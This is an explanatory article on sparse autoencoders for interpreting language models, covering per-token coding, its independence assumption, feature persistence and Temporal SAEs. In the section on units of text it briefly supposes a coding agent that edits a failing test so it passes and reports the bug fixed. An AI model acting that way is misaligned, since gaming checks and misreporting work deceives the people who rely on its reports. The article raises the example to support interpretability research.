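# Sparse dictionary features for spans and whole sequences of text

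## How a sparse autoencoder describes one token at a time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a short list of features. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can name, such as a topic, a tone or a grammatical role. The method builds on sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to break natural images into simple parts. In 2023, two research groups showed that SAEs work on language models. They have since become a standard tool in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

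A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes one token of text at a time. This suits questions about individual words but is awkward for questions about a paragraph, a reply or a whole conversation. Since 2025, several groups have tried to build features for these longer spans.

### What a language model holds at each position

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then predicts the next token. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. An activation has 768 numbers in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two small open models used in much of this research.

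A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out some normalisation, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the activations at all positions after that layer. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most of the SAEs discussed below take their input from it.

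The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term applies the same transformation to every position separately. The attention term moves information between positions. For each token, the model computes a set of weights over the positions in the text, then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. Models that generate text from left to right give later positions a weight of zero, so the sum includes only vectors from the current token's position and earlier ones.

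After a few layers, the activation at the word "energy" also holds traces of the sentence, and often of the page. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected the activation at one position onto the space spanned by the activations before it, and found that a context of 500 tokens accounts for up to 80% of its variance. Some of that overlap would occur by chance, because 500 vectors span a good part of the activation space, but the activations were also far more structured over time than an artificial signal the team built for comparison. Information about earlier text may also collect at particular tokens. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, cite a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that the activation at a full stop carries summary information about the sentence it closes.

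### From an activation to a code

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents many more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large models. An SAE applies this idea by searching for a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that a sum of only a few of them comes close to any given activation.

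The encoder comes first. It multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector (the bias), and applies a rule $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

The output $f$ is the code. It has one entry per feature, and each entry gives the strength of that feature in this activation. The decoder then multiplies every feature's direction by its strength and adds the results up:

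$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training adjusts both matrices over many millions of activations to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. People, or another language model, describe each feature after training by looking at the texts where it is strong, because nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should match.

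A toy case shows the mechanics. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has four directions: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). To keep it simple, let the encoder use the same four directions, with no bias, and let the sparsity rule keep only the largest result. For the activation (2, 5) the encoder computes

- 2 for the first feature,
- 5 for the second,
- 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2 for the third,
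- 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.4 for the fourth.

The rule keeps the 5.2, so the code is (0, 0, 5.2, 0). The decoder returns 5.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.12, 4.16). The reconstruction misses by (−1.12, 0.84), a squared error of 1.96, which is about 7% of the activation's squared length of 29. With that error, one number and the name of one feature can stand in for the activation.

A real SAE does the same with, say, 2,304 numbers and 16,384 features, and it repeats the computation separately at every position. The formulas don't use the code from the previous token. The input activation may contain a lot of information about earlier text, but the SAE treats each activation as if it were drawn independently of the others, and this assumption has drawbacks.

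### Four tools that later methods borrow

The penalty on total strength makes features look weaker than they are, because shrinking a strength lowers the penalty. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of the code at each token, as in the toy case with $k = 1$. But every token then gets the same number of features, however much there is to describe.

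Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed the rule that every token uses exactly $k$ features. During training, their version keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ activations, so tokens use $k$ features on average. After training, a fixed threshold selects the features instead, so a token's code no longer depends on the rest of the batch. In one trained model, the number of active features ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others, and the marker that opens a text was among the tokens with the fewest.

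A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, addresses a different fault. In a large dictionary a specific feature can take over part of a general one: Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, show a feature for female names and words that stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary was big enough to hold a separate "Lily" feature. Their remedy is to nest smaller dictionaries inside the large one and to add up the reconstruction errors of all of them,

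$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{m}$ uses only the first $m$ features (they also add a small term against features that never become active). The first features have to reconstruct the activation without help, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves the detail to the later ones.

The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, computes one code from several activations at once and uses it to reconstruct each of them. With activations $a^{l}$ from several layers $l$, the formulas are

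$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^{l} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A feature therefore has one strength but a separate direction for each activation it helps to reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues used it across layers, and across different models, but the algebra would work just as well for activations from neighbouring tokens.

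### How researchers score an SAE

Two measures of reconstruction recur, and they are easy to confuse. The fraction of variance explained, as Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, define it, is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

so 1 is perfect. Their BatchTopK SAEs, with 20 active features per token on average, reached 0.95 on Pythia-160M and 0.76 on Gemma-2-2B. The normalised error (nMSE) that Der and colleagues report is

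$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2},$$

where 0 is perfect; the 7% in the toy case is this quantity for a single activation. Their per-token SAE scored 0.162 on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open chat model. It would be wrong to read that as 84% of the variance explained. The second formula divides by the full squared length of the activations, including whatever part all of them share, and so it tends to give a more flattering figure when the average activation lies far from zero.

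Neither number means much without the number of active features, written $L_0$, because an SAE that can use more features will nearly always reconstruct better. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give a typical range of 20 to 200 active features per token in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs. They also point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one active feature each, but we would learn nothing from it. Across the more than 200 SAEs they trained, better scores on reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably bring better results on practical tasks.

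The automated interpretation score is an attempt to measure readability directly. In the SAEBench version, a language model receives texts on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then gets new texts, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and has to predict from the description alone which are which. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes the score as the share of correct predictions over $M$ texts,

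$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m],$$

with $y_m$ recording whether the feature is really active in text $m$ and $\hat{y}_m$ the prediction. There is a finer-grained variant. *Group-SAE* (2024) distinguishes "detection", in which the model picks out whole sequences as above, from "fuzzing", in which it has to pick out the individual tokens where the feature is active.

These scores should be treated with some caution. Bhalla and colleagues measured averages between 0.81 and 0.85 for every SAE they trained, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 across features, and they warn that both writing and judging the descriptions are very noisy. A gap of 0.02 between two methods is probably not meaningful. The examples used to write a description can also be too short to show much about whether a feature follows something that lasts for a page. In *Group-SAE*, they are 32 tokens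 each. A high score also doesn't show that a feature is interesting, since a feature for full stops is easy to describe and predict.

### Twenty features per token, and a thousand tokens

With 20 active features, the code for a single token is short enough to read. A reply of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 codes, or 20,000 feature strengths. Some features repeat, and one for the topic of the reply may come up hundreds of times, but somebody still has to decide which feature strengths belong together and which matter. The record of an AI agent at work can easily reach 100,000 tokens, which at the same rate gives two million feature strengths from one layer.

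Twenty active features per token is also at the low end. Der and colleagues allowed 128 on a collection of chats in which a message averages roughly 170 tokens, so an average message yields more than 21,000 entries. The number grows further when tracing how features influence one another across layers. For a ten-message conversation of only 250 tokens, Der and colleagues calculate that a diagram of four layers, with a node for every active feature at every token, would have about 128,000 nodes. The diagram would have about 5,000 nodes if each message had a single code.

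It therefore seems natural to want features for units of text larger than a token. Bhalla and colleagues use the example "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." Unlike a feature for a capitalised first word, which applies to one token, a feature for plant biology applies to the whole sentence, and a reader would like to see it only once.

A span is any run of consecutive tokens. The shortest useful span is a phrase, such as "the process by which", which does one job in the sentence above, so one code is enough for its four tokens. A passage is a longer stretch of text, from a few sentences to some pages, in which topic and style become visible. In a conversation, the unit is usually the turn, which is one message by the user or the assistant. A whole turn can be a refusal, flattery or a mistake. Many current models also write out their reasoning before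 they answer. A step is one sentence or line of that reasoning, and it may set up a calculation, check an earlier result or abandon an approach.

The largest unit is the trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, including the messages, reasoning, actions and tool outputs. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some properties of a trajectory may not appear in any smaller unit. For example, a coding agent might open a failing test, edit the test so that it passes, and report that the bug is fixed. Opening or editing a test is ordinary, but the combination of the three actions is a problem, and they may be thousands of tokens apart.

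These units also differ in how easily a program can find them. Chat formatting marks where each turn begins, and line breaks or full stops work well enough to separate steps. Passages have no such marks, so the researcher has to choose a length or a rule for cutting the text, and that choice affects what the features can represent.

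## What is lost when positions are encoded separately

In the earlier example, "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy", a per-token SAE has to activate the plant-biology feature separately on "plants", "convert" and "sunlight", because it cannot record the topic once for the whole sentence. Each activation uses up part of a limited budget.

### The same feature at every token

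Suppose a TopK SAE keeps two features per token. The plant-biology feature would have a strength of 3 at each of the last five words, and each word also has two features of its own, which describe its meaning or grammar.

| Word | Strengths of the word's own features | Strengths the SAE keeps | Plant-biology feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| plants | 5 and 2 | 5 and 3 | on |
| convert | 4 and 3.5 | 4 and 3.5 | off |
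| sunlight | 5 and 4 | 5 and 4 | off |
| into | 2 and 1 | 3 and 2 | on |
| energy | 6 and 2.5 | 6 and 3 | on |

The topic is the same throughout, but the feature is on for "plants", "into" and "energy" and off for the other two words. It dropped out wherever a word had two stronger features of its own, so a researcher looking for something that the three words have in common would find nothing. This is spurious localization, in which a property of a whole region appears to belong to particular words.

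An SAE with a penalty on total strength has the same problem for a slightly different reason. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others and the activation's component along it has size $c$, giving the feature strength $f$ adds $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$ to the loss. This is smallest at $f = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 4$, the threshold is 2, so if the topic's component drifts between 1.8 and 2.2 over a paragraph, the best code turns the feature on and off repeatedly even though the component has hardly changed.

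Automated interpretation can miss when a feature turns on and off within a text. A plant-biology feature that does this in texts on plant biology will do well in the "detection" test, which only concerns whole texts. The "fuzzing" test should reveal the problem, since the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and has to decide whether the marks are in the right places.

The repetition also uses up entries. Of the 20,000 entries for a 1,000-token reply, a feature for the topic could take 1,000, and features for the language, genre and speaker could take 3,000 more. An encoder with access to earlier positions could record each of the four once, when it becomes clear, and again only if it changes. If the text switched from English to Cantonese, the code would show one change of language at that point. The remaining entries could describe what is new at each token.

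It is less clear that the sparsity penalty discourages features for whole regions from forming. A feature active at 1,000 positions incurs the penalty 1,000 times, but it also reduces the reconstruction error at each of those positions, so the balance at each position is no worse than for a feature that marks a single word. The disadvantage appears only in comparison with an encoder that could incur the penalty once for the whole region.

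### Independence as a hidden assumption

The activations for a text can be written as a table with one row per position. The rows depend on one another. For example, a position in the middle of a long English passage never comes directly before one in the middle of a long Chinese passage. A per-token SAE compresses this table one row at a time, and Lubana and colleagues worked out what this assumes about language.

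They start from a Bayesian reading of sparse coding that Olshausen and Field gave in 1997. On this reading, training an SAE means searching for the most probable codes, given the activations and some prior belief about what codes look like. Over $T$ positions, the standard loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert f_t \rVert_1 .$$

Bayes' rule, written in logarithms, has the same two parts:

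$$-\log P(f_1,\dots,f_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = -\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T \mid f_1,\dots,f_T) - \log P(f_1,\dots,f_T) + \text{const}.$$

The reconstruction error corresponds to the first term on the right, which measures how well the codes account for the activations. The penalty corresponds to the second, the prior. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum over positions into a product:

$$P(f_1,\dots,f_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t} \lVert f_t \rVert_1\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda \lVert f_t \rVert_1\big).$$

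When a joint probability is a product of one factor per position, the positions are independent. Here the factor is also the same at every position, so the assumption is that the codes are independent and identically distributed.

Ten consecutive tokens that share one feature with strength 3 incur a penalty of $30\lambda$, the same as ten tokens that each have a different, unrelated feature with strength 3. Under the prior, a paragraph that stays on its topic is therefore no more likely than one that changes topic at every word.

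Lubana and colleagues show that the result also holds for JumpReLU SAEs, which penalize the number of active features instead of their total strength, and for TopK SAEs, which use exactly $k$ features at each position. In BatchTopK SAEs, the positions in a training batch share a limit on the average number of active features. But this constraint is still a sum with one term per position, so the prior again splits into a product.

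The training objective treats positions as independent, but this does not force the codes themselves to be independent. Neighbouring activations share a lot of context, so an SAE will often give them some of the same features. However, the objective does not reward this. If two codes reconstruct an activation equally well with the same sparsity penalty, and only one is consistent with the codes before it, the objective does not favour that one.

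If the codes at all positions come from one distribution, the prior implies the same expected number of active features at token 5 as at token 500. That seems wrong for language, since much less has happened by token 5. This implication is limited, however, because the prior fixes only the distribution. Lubana and colleagues note in the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2026 that BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs let the number of active features vary from token to token. A BatchTopK SAE can therefore give more features to later tokens if this reduces the error, whereas a TopK SAE cannot.

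### When the budget is too small

The preprint adds a geometric result, the support-switching proposition. The support of a code is the set of its active features. Suppose the activations near some point can vary in $m$ directions, and the SAE may use only $K < m$ features for each activation. If the SAE reconstructs these activations well, some activations close to that point must have different supports.

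As long as the same $K$ features stay active, the decoder can only produce points in a flat $K$-dimensional region. The activations fill a region with more dimensions, so one set of features cannot reconstruct all of them accurately. The SAE therefore has to change which features are active somewhere in the neighbourhood.

In the toy dictionary from the previous section, a small change in the activation can change which feature is kept. The dictionary had four directions, including (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and kept one feature. For the activation (1.7, 5), the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 1.7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.02, slightly more than the 5 from (0, 1), so its feature is kept. For (1.6, 5) it gives 4.96, so the feature for (0, 1) is kept instead. The two activations are almost identical, but their codes have no feature in common. If a text moved smoothly from the first activation to the second,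 a reader of the codes would see one concept disappear and another appear.

Lubana and colleagues connect this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides what looks like one concept among several features. The explanation is plausible, but the proposition does not establish how often switches happen, and it assumes a low reconstruction error, which is doubtful for an SAE that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. It also concerns single activations, so position matters only if activations vary in more directions later in a text, which would need to be measured. The ICLR version omits this proposition but keeps the independence result and makes the point about tight budgets informally.

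### How activations change along a text

To see whether later activations really are richer, Lubana and colleagues estimated an effective number of dimensions at each position. They took the activations at position $t$ in many different texts, scaled them to length 1, and measured how evenly they spread over perpendicular directions. If $p_i(t)$ is the share of the total squared length along the $i$-th direction, the estimate is

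$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i(t)^2}.$$

If the total is spread equally over 100 directions, $d$ is 100. If half of it lies along one direction, $d$ is at most 4, however widely the rest is spread.

In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, this number rose steadily with position. When the team shuffled the positions within each text, which keeps the same activations but destroys their order, the number stayed nearly constant. They conclude that activations become denser as context builds up, and that explaining them takes more concepts.

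The first part of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The measure compares many texts at the same position, so it also rises when texts become more different from one another. If every activation contained one concept, drawn evenly from 10 possibilities at token 5 and from 100 at token 500, and each concept had its own direction perpendicular to the others, the measure would rise from 10 to 100. One feature would still be enough for each activation. Texts diverge as they go on, and this probably accounts for some of the observed rise. The measurement shows that position matters, but it doesn't establish how many more features a single late activation needs.

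The team also compared activations 5 to 20 tokens apart. In both models, the average similarity at a given distance varied noticeably with position in the text, so the signal did not behave the same way throughout.

The figure of up to 80% of the variance for 500 tokens of context should also be compared with baselines. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, 500 random directions would account for about 500/2,304, or 22%. The team used random directions as one baseline, and the context accounted for much more of the variance. But activations from any text tend to share some directions, so 500 activations from an unrelated document would probably also account for more than 22%. Some of the 80% may therefore reflect what all texts have in common rather than what is specific to the preceding context.

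Lubana and colleagues also tested how per-token SAEs handle this structure, using activations from short children's stories. They separated the activations into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part, each with about half of the signal's energy. They then scored how closely the similarities between the SAE's codes at different tokens matched the similarities in each part, with 1 being a perfect match. Three kinds of per-token SAE scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. The codes therefore contain some of the slow signal but follow the fast one better, which is roughly what one would expect from an objective that doesn't reward consistency.

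### Persistence of individual features

Measurements on whole activations do not show which features persist. Two texts could have the same similarity from token to token, one because it stays in French and the other because it stays on tax law. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore measured persistence one feature at a time, in BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Neither kind of SAE has a mechanism that links positions.

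For feature $j$ with direction $d_j$, they computed the projection $p_j^{(t)} = d_j^\top x^{(t)}$, which measures how far the activation at token $t$ points in the feature's direction. They then asked how much of the increase at an active token remains $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}.$$

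Suppose a feature's projection is 1 on average, 5 at tokens where the feature is active, and 3 ten positions later. Then $R_j(10)$ is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so half of the increase remains. A value of 0 means the projection has returned to its average.

Some persistence would appear in any grammatical text, because the words within a sentence are related. To isolate the effect of longer context, Luo and colleagues built a shuffled control by joining sentences so that neighbouring ones always came from different documents. Each sentence stays intact, but the resulting text has no continuing subject.

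They measured distances from 1 to 512 tokens. In natural documents, median persistence was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, but in shuffled ones it had fallen to about zero well before that. They summarized the decline with a power law, in which persistence at distance $\tau$ is proportional to $\tau^{-\beta}$. The exponent $\beta$ was about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled ones. On those curves, persistence at 64 tokens is about 26% of its one-token value in a natural document and 2% to 3% in a shuffled one.

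This control addresses the weakness in the 80% figure by removing whatever all texts have in common. It shows that features of ordinary per-token SAEs pick up signals that depend on the document and last for hundreds of tokens, but not that the model stores a signal once and carries it forward. A feature for tax law may return to a high value because the word "deduction" appears again, and $R_j(\tau)$ counts that the same way as a signal carried forward. The rate of decline also differed widely between features, so one fixed window or decay rate would suit some of them badly.

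Luo and colleagues then tested whether earlier codes contain anything that the current code has missed. They took the SAE's usual reconstruction and added a contribution from the code $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_{\mathrm{ctx}}^{(t)} = \hat{x}^{(t)} + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\big(w_\tau \odot f^{(t-\tau)}\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each feature's earlier strength by that feature's own weight in $w_\tau$. A weight of 0.1 adds a tenth of the earlier strength in the same direction. The team fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the error on 100 others.

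The gain was real but very small. Using the code from one token earlier reduced the reconstruction error on Pythia-160M by 0.89% for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.61% for the Matryoshka SAE, and on Gemma-2-2B by about 0.40% for both. The gains on Pythia shrank to 0.22% and 0.13% at a distance of 32 tokens, and those on Gemma to about 0.02% at 16 tokens. When the earlier codes came from shuffled documents, the error rose slightly. The weights for one token back were positive for 76% to 91% of features, depending on the model and the SAE, so most features tended to continue in the same direction.

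These percentages are shares of the error left by the SAE, which was already small for Pythia. The BatchTopK SAE there explained about 94% of the variance, so 0.89% of the remainder is roughly 0.05% of the total. The correction used only one earlier position at a time and one fixed weight per feature, so a more flexible method might recover more. Still, the result suggests that per-token SAEs do not lose much of the contextual information needed for reconstruction. The current activation already contains most of the context, and the SAE encodes it again at each token. The better argument against per-token coding is that it scatters this information over many positions, in a form that is hard to read.

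### What the model itself reads

There is a reasonable case for encoding each position separately. The MLP at each layer takes as input only the activation at its own position. So does the model's last step, which turns the final activation into a prediction of the next token. The topic of a passage can affect either of them only if it is present in that one activation, where a per-token SAE can look for it. A feature computed from 50 positions might not correspond to anything that any part of the model uses directly.

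Attention complicates this argument. Until the last attention layer, a model can still fetch information from earlier positions, so the activation at one position need not be complete. For example, the early-layer activation at a closing quotation mark in a novel might be nearly the same whether the detective or the suspect has just spoken, because a later layer can look up the speaker when needed. The same vector then means different things in the two scenes, and we can't tell the scenes apart from a description of that vector alone. If we counted only what the model can read at the current position, we would be treating it as a model that predicts each word from only the previous one.

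Whether encoding positions separately loses information the model could use depends on the layer. After the last attention layer, nothing more can arrive from other positions, so the single activation is all the model has to work with. Lubana and colleagues also found a difference between layers when they trained Temporal Feature Analysis, their method for separating what the context predicts from what is new, on Llama-3.1-8B. The predicted part made up most of the code's magnitude halfway through the model, but not at a layer about 81% of the way through. They suggest that the model discards context it no longer needs as it settles on the next token, and that the assumptions behind per-token SAEs may be right for deep layers but wrong for early and middle ones, though they say this needs further investigation.

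Single-position codes are still valid in a model with attention, but they are incomplete because they leave out how the model can combine the contents of different activations. When attention fetches information, it computes a separate vector from each earlier activation before adding the vectors up, so it is still useful to know what each activation contains.

Encoding many positions together also has a risk, because the encoder could combine information in ways that the language model never does. A feature might then describe the encoder's own computation instead of the model's. If the encoder also chained calculations from one position to the next, researchers would have to interpret the encoder before they could use it to interpret the model. The proposed methods differ greatly in how much freedom they give the encoder. Luo and colleagues add one decay rate per feature in their Persistent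 SAEs, or about 16,000 parameters in all. They estimate that the attention module in Temporal Feature Analysis has about a billion parameters for a dictionary of the same size.

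## Rewarding features that stay the same on neighbouring tokens

Temporal SAEs, which Bhalla and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, differ from ordinary SAEs only in their training loss. The loss rewards features in one part of the dictionary for having similar strengths at neighbouring tokens. The encoder still computes each code from a single activation with the usual formula, and the model has no more parameters than an ordinary SAE of the same size. A reply of 1,000 tokens still has 1,000 codes, but if the method works, many of those codes will contain the same few features, and a reader can see where a topic starts and stops.

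### Slow and fast variables

The method starts from a simple model of how people produce language. A speaker's choice of token at position $t$ depends on the text so far and on two sets of hidden variables. The high-level variables $u_t$ include the topic and the speaker's intent. The low-level variables $v_t$ concern the current word, such as its grammatical gender. The language model's activation combines the two, $x_t = g(u_t, v_t)$. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the high-level variables are nearly the same at any two positions $t$ and $t'$ in a text, and that they account for most of the activation by themselves:

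$$u_t \approx u_{t'}, \qquad \lVert g(u_t, 0) - x_t \rVert \le \epsilon.$$

The first assumption fails for a long conversation that changes subject, but the basic version of the loss only needs it to hold for neighbouring tokens. The assumption that slow variables are semantic and fast variables are syntactic is more doubtful. The word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence in one token, while the indentation of a program continues for pages. Training can only reward a feature for lasting, so it would tend to put indentation in the high-level group and "not" in the low-level group.

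The idea that slowly changing signals carry higher-level information is much older than language models. Luo and colleagues trace it to work by Peter Földiák in 1991 and to slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski described in 2002. In a video of a passing car, the brightness of each pixel changes from frame to frame, but there is a car in view the whole time. Slow feature analysis looks for a function of the input whose output $y$ changes as little as possible:

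$$\text{minimise } \mathbb{E}\big[(y_t - y_{t-1})^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[y_t] = 0, \quad \mathbb{E}[y_t^2] = 1.$$

Without the two conditions, a constant output would be a perfect but useless solution. A Temporal SAE avoids the same solution by comparing different texts.

### The loss, worked on two pairs

The dictionary has about 16,000 features. The first 20% form the high-level group and the rest the low-level group. The designers don't assign concepts to either group, so the names only describe what they hope to find there. The Matryoshka loss measures reconstruction twice, once from the high-level group alone and once from the whole dictionary, so the low-level features learn to fill in what the high-level ones miss.

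For the contrastive part, training uses pairs of adjacent activations, shuffled so that a batch of $N$ pairs comes from many texts. Let $z^{(i)}_{t-1}$ and $z^{(i)}_t$ be the high-level parts of the two codes in pair $i$. Their cosine similarity $s$ is 1 if they have the same features in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no active feature in common. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z^{(i)}_t,\, z^{(i)}_{t-1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z^{(i)}_t,\, z^{(j)}_{t-1})}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z^{(i)}_t,\, z^{(i)}_{t-1})}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(z^{(j)}_t,\, z^{(i)}_{t-1})}}.$$

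Each fraction is large when a code is more similar to its neighbour than to codes from the other pairs, which serve as negative examples. Bhalla and colleagues add this loss to the reconstruction loss with a weight of 1.

For example, a batch might contain two pairs, one from a text on photosynthesis and one from a text on tax law, and the high-level group might have only three features: plant biology, tax law and quotation. If the codes are (3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) in the photosynthesis pair and (0, 4, 0) and (0, 3, 0) in the tax pair, the similarity $s$ is 1 within each pair and 0 between the texts. Every fraction is then $e^1/(e^1 + e^0)$ = 2.718/3.718 = 0.731, and its negative logarithm is 0.313. Each of the two sums averages to 0.313, so the loss is 0.63. This is the lowest possible loss for a batch of two, because feature strengths are never negative and so $s$ stays between 0 and 1.

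The second photosynthesis token could instead have the code (0, 0, 4), because the quotation feature has displaced the topic, or all four tokens could have the same code, (3, 3, 0). The table compares the contrastive loss with a similarity penalty that has no negative examples, the average of $\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2^2$ over the pairs.

| High-level codes | Contrastive loss | Bare penalty |
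|---|---|---|
| Each topic feature stays on in its own text | 0.63 | 1 |
| The plant-biology feature drops out at the second token | 1.01 | 13 |
| All four tokens have the same code | 1.39 | 0 |

The penalty alone is lowest for codes that carry no information about either text, whereas the contrastive loss is highest for those codes. Bhalla and colleagues give this as the reason for the negative examples. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a later study of reinforcement learning that uses Temporal SAEs, gives the same reason.

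In practice, a bare penalty need not cause collapse, because constant codes reconstruct activations badly, so the reconstruction loss penalises them. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a version with the bare penalty on Pythia-160M, more features were active and the high-level features were less smooth than with the contrastive loss. The penalty seems to have had too little effect, and a heavier weight might have changed the results. Still, with the version they tested, accuracy fell by 0.07 for classifiers that predict a text's subject from five features.

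The source of the negative examples also influences what the features represent. If the negatives come from other texts, the loss rewards anything that distinguishes one text from another, including its language or layout. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same kind of loss to patches of video, with negatives from the same clip as well as from other clips, so features have to distinguish things within one scene.

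### What the codes contain

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same size. They examined the codes with probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from feature strengths. The main texts were questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and they took the codes from the last 20 tokens of each question. The probes predicted the subject, which question a token came from, or the token's part of speech. Some used the whole dictionary, and others used only the 1, 5, 10 or 20 features that best separated the classes.

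The Temporal SAEs did clearly better than both baselines on subject and source question, and as well or only slightly worse on part of speech. This held for both models, and on Wikipedia articles and web pages. The result for source question is less surprising, since the training loss directly rewards codes that differ between texts. Subject is a better test because nothing in training connects two different questions on the same subject, such as law. But questions on one subject share vocabulary and format, so a probe can succeed without very abstract features.

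When each group was probed separately, the high-level group held more information about subject and source, but part of speech was about equally available from both groups. The high-level features cannot leave out grammar because the reconstruction loss requires them to approximate the whole activation by themselves. In the Matryoshka SAEs, the first 20% of features held nearly all the information of every kind.

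The Temporal SAEs were only slightly worse at reconstruction than BatchTopK. They explained 94% of the variance on Pythia and 75% on Gemma, about one percentage point less on each. The average interpretation score on Pythia was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for Matryoshka and 0.85 for BatchTopK, and all three methods scored 0.83 on Gemma. These differences are within the noise of such scores. Luo and colleagues, who trained their own versions, found a slightly larger gap in reconstruction on Gemma (70% of the variance compared with 73%). They also found that 21% of the Temporal SAE's features on Pythia never became active, compared with 9% for BatchTopK. In the original experiments, BatchTopK had the larger share of unused features on both models.

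In the original paper, Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abstract algebra. They then plotted the eight most active features across the combined text. With the Temporal SAE, different features became active in different texts and stayed fairly steady within them. For example, a feature described as "Historical literature and academic writing" was active in the *Animal Farm* article. The baselines' top features either fluctuated from token to token or stayed active across all four texts. The team also thought this steadiness would make the Temporal SAE's features suitable for comparing replies in preference data and for steering.

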